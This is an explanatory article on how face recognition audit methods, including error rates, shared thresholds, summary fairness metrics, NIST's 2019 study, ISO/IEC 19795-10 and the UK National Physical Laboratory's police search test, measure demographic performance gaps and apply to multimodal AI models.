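# Using Face Recognition Audit Methods to Test Multimodal AI Models for Demographic Performance Gaps

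## How face recognition audits measure differences between groups

Face recognition software compares photographs to determine whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to check passports, and police use it to search for suspects. Its accuracy varies between demographic groups, and *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) traces reports of such gaps back to at least 2002. An audit for these gaps counts two kinds of mistake: matching photographs of different people, and failing to match photographs of the same person. It then compares how often each mistake happens to women and men, to old and young people, or to people of different races.

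Researchers now run similar tests on multimodal models, which take images (and sometimes audio or video) together with text and output text or a score. Some of these tests reuse photographs and formulas from face recognition.

Specialists call a gap between groups a demographic differential. According to *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025), the international vocabulary standard for biometrics defines it as the extent to which a system's outcomes differ across socially recognized parts of the population. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests, prefers the term to "bias". Its slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated December 2025) explain that "bias" already means different things in statistics, sociology and electrical engineering.

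### Recognition and classification

Face recognition includes verification and identification. In verification, a system compares two photographs, such as one of a traveller at a gate and the portrait in a passport, to decide whether they show the same person. In identification, it compares one photograph with a database of many people. Classification is a different task, in which the system assigns an image to a category, such as an age band or a diagnosis, without comparing it with a second image.

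People confuse face classification with face recognition, and this has shaped the public argument about bias. Two studies from MIT found that commercial software often got the sex of black women wrong. Many writers then cited those studies as proof that face recognition is biased, although neither had tested recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object to this in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's large study of demographic effects, and ask that every report of bias name the type of algorithm tested. Developers build a classifier around classes they know in advance, whereas a recognition algorithm has no built-in representation of any particular person and usually works on people who were not in its training data. A classification error also concerns only one person's photograph, while a recognition comparison involves up to two people, and the age, sex and race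 of both affect the result.

### From photograph to decision

*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps in face recognition. Software finds the face in a photograph, aligns it and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding or template. The software does the same with a second photograph, then computes a similarity score that measures how alike the two lists are. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the software declares a match.

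Developers use different scales for the scores, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns against treating any of these numbers as the probability of a match. A threshold therefore applies only to one algorithm, and often only to one version of it.

A multimodal model is given two photographs and a written question. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked models how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that two face images showed the same person. They used the answer as a similarity score, on which an auditor can set a threshold. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, had earlier asked for a "yes" or "no". That answer comes without a score, so the auditor can neither see nor set the implicit threshold at which the model switches from "no" to "yes".

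General-purpose models also lack the training on identity-labelled faces that dedicated systems get, and this made them much less accurate in the 2025 test. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of 6,000 pairs of photographs, the best open model answered 93.3% of pairs correctly and a dedicated system 99.8%. On pairs taken about 30 years apart, the same two scored 66.0% and 98.3%.

### Pairs and error rates

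To test verification, an auditor collects genuine pairs, each showing one person twice, and impostor pairs, each showing two different people. The system scores every pair. Two rates follow for any threshold T:

- False match rate, FMR(T) = impostor pairs scoring T or more ÷ all impostor pairs
- False non-match rate, FNMR(T) = genuine pairs scoring below T ÷ all genuine pairs

Raising the threshold T rejects more impostor pairs but also more genuine ones, so the operator of a given system can reduce one error rate only by increasing the other. Auditors often summarize this tradeoff with the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. The EER is useful for ranking systems, but few operators would run a system at that threshold. According to Grother and colleagues, the target FMR for access control is typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in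 1,000.

The choice of impostor pairs, which are images of two different people, greatly affects how many false matches an audit finds. Random selection pairs many young women with old men, and almost any system can tell them apart. Grother and colleagues reject the practice because it understates the false matches that would occur in real use. The alternative is to use matched impostors, who are of the same sex, age band, and race or region. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running table of results, reports false matches on such pairs.

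Audits of identification use a separate pair of rates. A mated search looks for someone who is in the database, and a non-mated search looks for someone who is not. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that still return someone at or above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. Some police investigators set no threshold and have the software return, say, the 50 closest faces for a human to review. Every non-mated search then returns candidates, so the FPIR is 100% for every group and doesn't measure differences between them.

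Which type of error causes harm depends on how the system is used. When NIST released the 2019 study, Patrick Grother said that a false non-match on a phone means the owner has to try again, while a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. Sometimes an error helps the person in the photograph, as when someone who was refused a visa reapplies under a new name and the system misses the match.

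### One system, two groups

This example uses an invented system and two groups of people, A and B. In group A, impostor scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and genuine scores follow one with mean 5. In group B, the means are 0.5 and 5.5. Every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, and the system uses the same threshold for everyone.

| Shared threshold | FMR, A | FMR, B | B's FMR ÷ A's | Difference in FMR | FNMR, A | FNMR, B |
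|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28% | 6.68% | 2.9 | 4.41 points | 0.135% | 0.023% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 0.49 points | 2.28% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 | 0.02 points | 15.9% | 6.68% |

At a threshold of 3, an impostor pair from group A passes only if it scores at least three standard deviations above the average for that group's impostor pairs, which happens 0.135% of the time. For group B, two and a half standard deviations is enough, which happens 0.62% of the time. B's genuine pairs also score half a point higher, so B has fewer false non-matches than A, despite having more false matches. Which group the system treats worse therefore depends on which error matters more.

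Krishnapriya and colleagues ran four face matchers on police mugshots of 10,350 African-American and 2,769 Caucasian people. All four produced higher scores for African-Americans, both for impostor pairs (two different people) and for genuine pairs (the same person). At a fixed threshold, African-Americans therefore had more false matches and generally fewer false non-matches.

This pattern does not always hold. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) shows that in each of three racial groups, women's impostor scores are higher than men's and their genuine scores are lower, so women get more of both errors. In the invented system, a group C with an impostor mean of 0.5 and a genuine mean of 4.5 would be in the same position, with an FMR of 0.62% and an FNMR of 6.68% at threshold 3.

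**The size of a gap depends on the threshold and on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference.** As the threshold rises from 2 to 4, B's false match rate goes from about 3 times A's to about 7 times, because a bell curve thins out proportionally faster further from its centre. Over the same range, the difference between the rates shrinks from more than 4 percentage points to 0.02. An auditor could truthfully report either that the gap had widened or that it had almost disappeared. False non-matches show the opposite pattern, with the ratio of A's rate to B's falling from 5.8 to 2.4 while the difference grows from 0.1 percentage points to more than 9.

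A fiftieth of a point sounds like nothing, and for unlocking a phone it may well be. A database search is another matter. NIST gives the formula for algorithms that search by making one comparison for each of the N people enrolled:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With 1,000 people enrolled, all from the same group as the person searched for, threshold 4 produces a false alarm in about 3% of non-mated searches for group A and about 21% for group B. A significant minority of search algorithms work differently, so an auditor has to run the searches on those algorithms and count the false alarms.

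### Separate thresholds

Suppose an auditor reports the equal error rate of each group instead. For A the two errors meet at threshold 2.5, and for B at threshold 3. Both groups have an EER of 0.62%. The gap has vanished from the report, although nothing about the system has changed and its users still face one threshold. **A separate threshold for each group hides a gap that a shared threshold creates.**

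Fixing the false match rate has the same effect. At an FMR of 0.135%, group A needs a threshold of 3 and group B needs 3.5, and both have an FNMR of 2.28%. This can be misleading. In the mugshot study, Krishnapriya and colleagues compared the groups at an equal FMR of 1 in 10,000. Two matchers looked better on Caucasian faces and two on African-American faces, even though all four matchers' scores had shifted in the same direction.

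D-prime, a measure of separation, has the same limitation. It is the distance between the genuine and impostor means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and it equals 5 for both group A and group B. For one of the real matchers, d-prime was nearly equal for African-American (6.69) and Caucasian (6.59) faces. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), African-American men had the best separation of four groups, but Caucasian men had the lowest false match rate under a shared threshold.

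Even with a separate threshold for each group, Group C's EER is 2.28%, more than three times that of A or B, because its impostor and genuine scores lie closer together. Per-group figures can therefore show that a system is worse at telling some people apart, but they don't show the gap caused by a group's scores being higher or lower overall.

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends using one threshold for all groups, according to Linghu and colleagues. They say that results at per-group thresholds overstate fairness and that most published work still reports them.

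There is a case for using separate thresholds as a remedy rather than as a way of reporting. *Face Recognition: Too Bias, or Not Too Bias?* (2020) found that giving each subgroup its own threshold improved performance, often by about one percentage point. Figures computed at per-group thresholds would correctly describe a system run this way, but almost no operator runs one, since a system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in front of the camera. Grother and colleagues also see a security problem. If passports recorded the holder's group so that the gate could look up the matching threshold, thieves would soon learn which countries' passports had the lenient setting.

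The simpler remedy is to raise the threshold for everyone, but this increases false non-matches in both groups. Raising it from 3 to 3.5 lowers B's false match rate to 0.135%, which was A's rate at the old threshold. A's false non-match rate rises from 2.28% to 6.68%, and B's from 0.62% to 2.28%.

### Errors, thresholds and labels

What an audit of this kind can establish depends on what counts as an error, who sets the threshold, and who assigned the group labels. This is true whether the audit tests a passport gate or a chatbot.

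Face recognition auditors must decide how to score comparisons when an algorithm cannot extract features from a photograph. NIST assigns these comparisons a similarity of zero, which counts as a false non-match if the photographs show the same person and a correct rejection if they do not. A multimodal model can also refuse to answer or return text that cannot be interpreted as an answer. Excluding these responses may produce a different gap between groups than counting them as errors.

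An operator normally sets the threshold to meet a policy, such as a limit on false matches. To imitate this in its table, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, then measures the FMR for each group. This works only if the system's scores are fine-grained enough to set a threshold for so low a rate.

Group labels are seldom plain facts. NIST takes sex and country of birth from government records and uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, choosing countries with little recent migration from other continents. Krishnapriya and colleagues, working from police records, corrected the details on 92 images and deleted three whose labels seemed wrong but were too ambiguous to fix. Where no records exist, researchers have to judge race or skin tone from the face, by eye or with software that may work better on some groups than on others. When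 a wrong label puts two people who look nothing alike in the same group, they make an easy impostor pair, and the group's measured false match rate comes out too low.

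## The US government test of 189 face recognition algorithms

NIST's December 2019 study is a full-scale example of such an audit. Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The developers submitted prototypes, and NIST ran them without retraining because organizations that use face recognition don't usually adapt it to their own data.

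The photographs came from four collections that US agencies had gathered in their ordinary work: police mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at the border. The border pictures fall short of the usual photographic standards because of limits on time and setting, but the other three collections mostly meet them. All four record age and sex, but only the mugshots record race. For the other three, NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for race and included only 24 countries.

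### Which groups had more errors

False match rates (FMRs) differed between groups far more than false non-match rates (FNMRs) did. One group's FMR was often 10 times another's, and sometimes more than 100 times. FNMRs usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

On the application portraits, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia generally had the most false matches, and people born in Eastern Europe had the fewest. South Asians and Central Americans had somewhat fewer than the highest groups. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Rates were also high for African Americans and Asians, though their order varied with sex and algorithm. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men with most algorithms. Children and old people had more than middle-aged people.

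Some algorithms from China were an exception to this pattern, with low false match rates on East Asian faces that were sometimes lower than on white faces. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a rough guide to whose faces were in the training data, which would mean the gap comes from training rather than from the faces themselves. They did not test this or try to explain the causes of the differences they found.

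False non-matches depended much more on the photograph. On the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates and black people the lowest. On the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates, especially older people. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, since police photographers use a setup designed to work for both dark and light skin. They also warn that the mugshot result might reflect ageing, if more years had passed between photographs in some groups than in others. On the application portraits, false non-matches were so rare that the gaps were hard to measure.

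Critics have since complained that NIST's images are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that false match gaps appear even on well-lit frontal portraits. The complaint is stronger for false non-matches, because underexposing dark skin or angling a camera badly for tall people can raise them for one group more than others.

Demographic gaps also depended on the algorithm. The false non-match rate (FNMR) ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%, and a low error rate leaves little room for a large gap between groups. A few developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. Search algorithms have access to the whole database, which some developers use to adjust the scores.

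### How NIST measured false matches

To set thresholds for the verification test, NIST ran 126 algorithms on about 93 million impostor pairs of mugshots. For each one, it chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 3 in 100,000 pairs matched, an FMR of 0.00003. It then applied the same threshold to 195 billion impostor pairs, made by comparing 442,019 application portraits with 441,517 portraits of other people. Each portrait came with the person's sex, age and country of birth, so NIST could count false matches for any combination, such as Polish men over 65 compared with Mexican women between 20 and 35.

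NIST used one threshold for everyone because nearly all real systems do. It reported both false positives and false negatives because how a system is used determines which error does harm.

Grother and colleagues criticize most academic studies for ignoring the fixed threshold. These studies typically compare false non-match rates at the same FMR for each group, which hides the gap in false matches, as the earlier worked example showed. Grother and colleagues advise readers to discount one such study, by El Khiyari and a co-author, which found better accuracy for men, white people and the elderly. Its best algorithm rejected 6% of genuine pairs even at a lenient FMR of 1%, and the paper did not disclose how impostors were paired.

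The way impostors are paired can affect the false match rate as much as the choice of algorithm. A study for the Department of Homeland Security, using one leading commercial algorithm, found that pairing impostors by age, sex and race rather than at random raised the false match rate about a hundredfold. In NIST's own example, the rate rose more than tenfold within every country.

Matched impostors are also more realistic, because someone using a stolen passport would pick one whose holder was of the same sex and about the same age. NIST suspects that random pairing came from fingerprint testing, where genetics seems to have little effect on the fine detail of the ridges.

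When comparing photos of different people of the same sex and country, one of the more accurate algorithms had a false match rate (FMR) of 0.000046 on Polish faces and 0.0024 on Vietnamese faces, about 50 times higher. Even the Polish rate is above the nominal 0.00003, because NIST had set the threshold using randomly paired mugshots. An operator who sets the threshold using pairs matched on sex and country will get a higher threshold and more false non-matches. Australia's foreign affairs department accepts some of this increase in false non-matches by using only same-sex impostors in its tests.

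Grother and colleagues also refuse to average results across algorithms, which they compare to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A headline such as "face recognition is ten times worse for women" would not describe any particular product. An operator usually runs one algorithm, so the useful figure is that algorithm's demographic gap. NIST therefore published more than 1,200 pages of charts, mostly one chart per algorithm.

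### The current tables

NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes the gaps in a running table, last updated on 5 March 2025. For false matches, it divides people into 50 groups, from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and uses matched impostors at an overall FMR of 0.00003. The table gives the best and worst group rates, several summary figures, and ratios for particular comparisons, such as women to men. To calculate that ratio, NIST divides the geometric mean of the women's rates over all 25 combinations of region and age by the same mean for men.

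The false non-match table breaks results down only by the five regions, so it would miss a problem confined to older women, for example. It also uses a stricter threshold, set for an overall FMR of 0.00001. The tables therefore don't show both error rates for a group at the same threshold, although Grother and colleagues asked other researchers in 2019 to report them that way.

Slides that NIST updated in December 2025 give more recent figures. At a nominal false match rate of 0.00003, the algorithm innovatrics_011 had actual rates of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men and more than 400 times the nominal rate.

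Not every product has such gaps. In NIST's examples from searches, one algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, while another's rate for every group was no more than three times its rate for Eastern European women. NIST says that some developers have addressed the problem since 2019, though the error rates of leading algorithms still generally differ between groups. It advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives.

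### Summarizing many groups in one number

Comparing hundreds of algorithms by reading 50 rates for each is impractical, so auditors use summary measures. NIST discussed these measures in Interagency Report 8429, which it released as a draft in July 2022. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported at the time that demographic gaps had shrunk, but that it was difficult to measure how much.

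Take an invented system with four groups, all at the same threshold:

| Group | False matches per 100,000 impostor pairs | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4% |
| B | 4 | 2% |
| C | 4 | 2% |
| D | 16 | 1% |

Three measures of the false match gap follow:

- Worst-to-best ratio = highest rate ÷ lowest rate = 16 ÷ 1 = 16
- Ratio to the geometric mean = highest rate ÷ geometric mean of all rates = 16 ÷ 4 = 4
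- Gini coefficient = [n ÷ (n − 1)] × [sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j ÷ (2n² × mean rate)] = 0.60

The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product, here the fourth root of 1 × 4 × 4 × 16, which is 4.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares every pair of groups. The six pairs differ by 3, 3, 15, 0, 12 and 12, which add up to 45. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the sum is 90. Dividing this by 2 × 4² × 6.25, where 4 is the number of groups and 6.25 is their mean rate, gives 0.45. Multiplying by n ÷ (n − 1), here 4/3, raises the result to 0.60. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) explains that this factor corrects a downward bias when there are few groups. A result of 0 means that all groups have the same rate, and 1 means that a single group has all the errors.

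NIST's table has two other measures. One divides the highest rate by the ordinary mean, which gives 2.56 here. The other is the average of |log₁₀(rate ÷ geometric mean)|, which gives 0.30, meaning that rates typically differ from the geometric mean by a factor of 2.

### What the summary measures hide

The worst-to-best ratio uses only the highest and lowest rates, so B and C could have any rate between 1 and 16 and the ratio would still be 16. The ratio also depends heavily on the lowest rate, which is based on the fewest errors and is therefore the least certain. If group A happened to have no false matches in the test, the ratio would be undefined.

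The ratio to the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient use every group, but they can improve when the system gets worse. Suppose the false matches of B and C rise from 4 to 16 per 100,000, level with D, while the other groups' rates stay the same. The worst-to-best ratio stays at 16, but the ratio to the geometric mean falls from 4 to 2 and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.31, because most groups now have equally high rates. The geometric mean also becomes zero if any group has no errors, a problem that Vemury and Howard (2022) listed as unresolved in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*.

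None of these measures shows how high the error rates are. The Security Industry Association, the trade body for security companies, makes this point in the industry's defence in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It gives the example of an algorithm with an FMR of 0.1% for black women, 10 times its rate for white men, and stresses that neither rate exceeds 0.1%.

That description is fair for a single comparison but not for a database search. If 1,000 people from the searched person's own group are enrolled, the formula given earlier yields a false alarm in about 63% of non-mated searches at an FMR of 0.1%, and in about 10% at an FMR of 0.01%.

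The false alarm rate also depends on the make-up of the database. NIST gives the example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between the sexes. A search for a woman who is not enrolled produces a false alarm about 18% of the time, and a search for a man who is not enrolled does so less than 1% of the time, even though women are the minority.

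The way an auditor draws the groups can also hide a gap. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, give the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, whose Gini coefficient is 0.25. If the auditor merges the two groups that have 5 errors each, both remaining groups have 10 and the coefficient drops to 0. Howard and colleagues recommend that auditors always state how they formed the groups and how large each one is.

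### Scores that combine both errors

Some researchers have combined the gaps in FMR and FNMR into one score. Each version of the score has a weight, α, between 0 and 1, that sets how much false matches count. The table shows four versions for groups A to D, with α set to 0.5.

| Score | Formula | No gap | Groups A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 1 − [α × largest difference in FMR + (1 − α) × largest difference in FNMR] | 1 | 0.985 |
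| Inequity Rate | (highest FMR ÷ lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR ÷ lowest FNMR)^(1 − α) | 1 | 8 |
| Worst-case Error-Rate Metric | (highest FMR ÷ geometric mean FMR)^α × (highest FNMR ÷ geometric mean FNMR)^(1 − α) | 1 | 2.83 |
| GARBE | α × Gini of FMR + (1 − α) × Gini of FNMR | 0 | 0.47 |

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate comes from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, and the Inequity Rate comes from NIST. Öztürk and colleagues also credit NIST's Grother with the Worst-case Error-Rate Metric. Howard and colleagues tested the Fairness Discrepancy Rate and the Inequity Rate on real error rates for 126 algorithms across eight groups, which they copied by hand from the charts in NIST's 2019 study. They then proposed GARBE, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability.

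The Fairness Discrepancy Rate did poorly because false match rates are so much smaller than false non-match rates that differences in false match rates barely affect the score. If group D's false matches rise tenfold, to 160 per 100,000, the score falls only from 0.985 to 0.984, while the Inequity Rate rises from 8 to about 25. On the NIST data, more than 95% of the algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1 on the Fairness Discrepancy Rate. Howard and colleagues found that α had to be above 0.99 for false matches to typically account for half of the measured gap.

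The Inequity Rate puts the two errors on more similar scales, but it has no upper limit and fails when any group's error rate is zero. GARBE avoids both problems, and its values on the NIST data were well spread, from 0.165 to 0.618. It was the only one of the three measures to meet all the paper's criteria for usability, although Howard and colleagues wrote both the criteria and GARBE.

None of the four scores shows whether the same people experience both errors. In the example, A has the highest false non-match rate and D has the highest false match rate. If A and D swapped their false non-match rates, D would have the highest rate of both errors, but all four scores would stay the same.

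Howard and colleagues point out that a system could treat all groups equally and still be useless, because it could reject every pair. They suggest plotting each algorithm's GARBE score against its overall FNMR and discarding any that another algorithm beats on both. This left nine of the 126 algorithms. One, from the Chinese company DiDi, had an FNMR of about 0.22% and a GARBE score of 0.54. Another, from Intellifusion, had a higher FNMR of 0.38% but a lower GARBE score of 0.37. The buyer still has to decide whether Intellifusion's smaller gap between groups is worth the extra errors.

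### The international standard

The standard for such audits, ISO/IEC 19795-10, was published in October 2024. For comparing more than two groups, it provides the ratio to the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient, both of which NIST describes as mandatory. According to Vemury and Howard, the drafting committee had deprecated scores that combine the two errors by late 2022. The published standard includes instructions for calculating these combined scores in a non-binding annex. Keeping the errors separate seems right because a combined score can hide so much.

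ISO/IEC (2024) also set rules for the steps before and after the calculation. Testers must write a plan that names the groups, the size of gap they want to detect and the sample they need. They must state how uncertain their estimates are and report how they set the threshold. They should not work out a person's group from the same photograph that the system compares. For example, a distorting lens could change how wide the face looks, and therefore its group label, while also changing the similarity score. This would create a false link between group and accuracy.

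For sex, the standard accepts only DNA or the person's own report. NIST's mugshots apparently would not meet this requirement, since Howard and colleagues say that law enforcement officers assigned the demographic labels.

The standard leaves regulators and buyers to define an acceptable gap. It also excludes software that estimates age, gender or emotion, so it does not cover many of the tasks that people give multimodal models. The text is due to change. *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute, lists January 2025 as the start of new work on the standard.

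### What NIST had that other auditors lack

Tests of multimodal models usually lack several things that NIST had, including a large number of image pairs. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a test finds no errors in N independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ N. To show that a group's FMR is no higher than 0.00003, an auditor therefore needs at least 100,000 impostor pairs from that group, or 5 million for 50 groups. In practice the auditor needs more, because the same photograph appears in many pairs, so the trials are not independent.

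A set of 6,000 pairs, the size of Labeled Faces in the Wild, is far too small for this. Even if every pair showed two different people and the model made no mistakes, its true FMR could be as high as 0.05%, about 17 times the rate at which NIST sets its thresholds. Splitting the pairs by group further increases the uncertainty.

NIST also had photographs from government files with recorded personal details, and it used none from the internet. Public face datasets often lack these details, and a multimodal model's training data may include their images.

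Finally, NIST could choose a threshold on one set of images and count the errors at that threshold on another set. An auditor cannot do this with a model that answers only "yes" or "no". Even when a multimodal model gives a score, the auditor has to write a question to get it, and the wording may affect the score.

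## The UK test of the police face search

UK police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database (PND). It holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone. Officers can search these with a picture of an unknown suspect from CCTV, a phone or social media. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the software behind these searches. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives each group's error rates at five thresholds, which shows how the gaps in one working system change as the threshold moves. NIST's tables can't show this because they use only one threshold for each type of error.

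The software was version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the current version was 5.9, and Cognitec told the outlet that its upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias.

### The volunteers and the database

The National Physical Laboratory reused test images that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to evaluate a different product, NEC's NeoFace. The images show 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. All of them consented to further tests of this kind. They stated their own gender and ethnicity; 98 were Asian, 111 black, 168 white and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The Asian volunteers mostly had Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi or similar backgrounds, so the results provide little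 evidence about East Asian faces, which had many false matches in NIST's study.

The laboratory built the database from about 180,000 real Metropolitan Police custody photographs of about 116,000 people. It balanced the photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders.

For the mated searches, where the right person is in the database, the laboratory enrolled one custody-style photograph of each volunteer and ran 3,513 searches with the others, which included selfies and pictures from phones and ordinary cameras. For the non-mated searches, it removed each volunteer's own photograph from the database and searched again with the same pictures plus the 401 enrolled photographs, for a total of 3,914 searches.

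With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches and second in two. It could not process the photograph in the remaining search, which the laboratory counted as returning no result. The ranking was therefore almost perfect for every group, and the gaps appear only when a threshold limits which candidates the officer sees.

### Results at five thresholds

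The table shows how often the software found the right person (TPIR) and how often it returned someone when the right person was not in the database (FPIR).

| Threshold | TPIR, Asian | TPIR, black | TPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, black | FPIR, white | FPIR, black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
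| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it missed about 13% of the black volunteers it should have found, compared with 2% of the Asian volunteers. At 0.8, it found nearly everyone, but the gap appeared in false matches instead. An auditor who saw only the first row would conclude that the software misses black people, while one who saw only the third would conclude that it falsely matches them.

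Grouping the results by ethnicity alone also hides differences by sex and age. At a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. Among Asian volunteers it was lower for women (3.0%) than for men (5.3%), although that difference could be chance. The FPIR was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

As the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.75 and then 0.7, the black FPIR goes from about 138 times the white rate to 10 times and then 4 times, while the difference between them grows from about 5 percentage points to 21 and then 39. The invented system in the first section showed the same pattern. The ratio falls partly because a black rate that has already reached 51% can't rise much further, while the white rate keeps rising.

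### One search behind the ratio of 138

If the volunteers supplied similar numbers of photographs, white people account for about 1,640 of the 3,914 non-mated searches. A rate of 0.04% would then be 0.7 of a search, which in practice means one.

The figure falls a little short of one because the laboratory appears to have averaged error rates by person. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a later report by the National Physical Laboratory, describes computing an error rate for each volunteer and then taking the mean for the group. If one of the 168 white volunteers had one false positive in 15 searches and the others had none, that person's rate would be 6.7% and the group's mean would be 0.04%.

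The standard error that the National Physical Laboratory gives for this rate is also 0.04%, and this points to the same conclusion. Suppose one person out of n has an error rate r and everyone else has zero:

- Mean = r ÷ n
- Sample variance = r² ÷ n
- Standard error = √(variance ÷ n) = r ÷ n

In that case, the mean always equals the standard error. The white men's rate was zero, so all the results are consistent with a single photograph of one white woman.

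The ratio of 138 is therefore very unreliable. If her photograph had scored slightly lower, the white rate would have been zero and the ratio undefined. One more false positive like hers would have cut the ratio to about 69. The usual 95% range for a count of one is about 0.03 to 5.6, which would put the ratio between 25 and more than 5,000, before allowing for uncertainty in the black rate.

The rate for black people is also less precise than the number of searches suggests. About 1,080 independent searches would give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, but the laboratory reports 1.5, presumably because someone who is falsely matched in one photograph is often falsely matched in the next. Adding more people would reduce the error more than adding selfies of the same people.

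The gap between white volunteers and the others at a threshold of 0.8 was far too large to be chance (p < 0.001), but its size is uncertain. The ratio of 10 at 0.75 is a much better figure to quote, because the white rate there represents about 40 searches. Wilding and Boffey's news article, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, gave a less stable ratio. It reported that false positives were almost 100 times more frequent for black women than for white women at certain settings. That is 9.9% divided by 0.1%, and the 0.1% seems to come from the same woman's photograph.

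### Three ways to count as equitable

The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if it passes any one of three tests:

1. Performance does not vary between groups, for example because there are no false positives at the chosen threshold.
2. Performance varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
3. The variation makes no real difference to the people affected, given the threshold and database in actual use.

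The second test is the weak one, because a system passes it more easily in a smaller study. At a threshold of 0.85, the FPIR was 1.2% for black women and 0% for white women, but the laboratory judged the differences too small to be significant. With the same rates but ten times as many volunteers, the system might well have failed. A buyer can conclude only that this study didn't establish a gap, since a study with 60 black women is too small to detect a small gap reliably.

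The third test addresses the right question but depends on facts about police practice. The laboratory's report on the Cognitec software doesn't give the threshold the police use. It also gives no overall verdict, although the laboratory's reports on two other products do give one. None of these reports covers the officers who review the results, who might correct the software's errors or add their own.

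### Who is harmed, and who is searched for

At a passport gate, a false non-match harms the person in front of the camera. In a police search of old footage, if the suspect in the CCTV image isn't in the database, a false positive can harm someone else, whose custody photograph appears in the results and who could become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The error doesn't harm the suspect in the image, and may even help them.

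FPIR counts errors by the group of the person searched for, so it measures this harm only indirectly. Most wrongly returned people belong to that group, but not all do. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted errors by the group of the person wrongly returned. It then examined how the results would change if the searches matched the make-up of the population, or of the people police arrest, instead of being spread evenly across groups.

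| Searches made up of | Searches returning someone | Black women among top candidates | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each group | 34% | 37% | 12% | 4% |
| The census population | 15% | 15% | 5% | 16% |
| People arrested | 13% | 9% | 16% | 29% |

In non-mated searches at a threshold of 0.7, black women are nine times as likely as white men to be the top false candidate if the searches are spread evenly across demographic groups. If the searches match the demographic mix of arrests, white men are three times as likely as black women to be the top false candidate, with the same software. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect equitability more than the algorithm's bias does.

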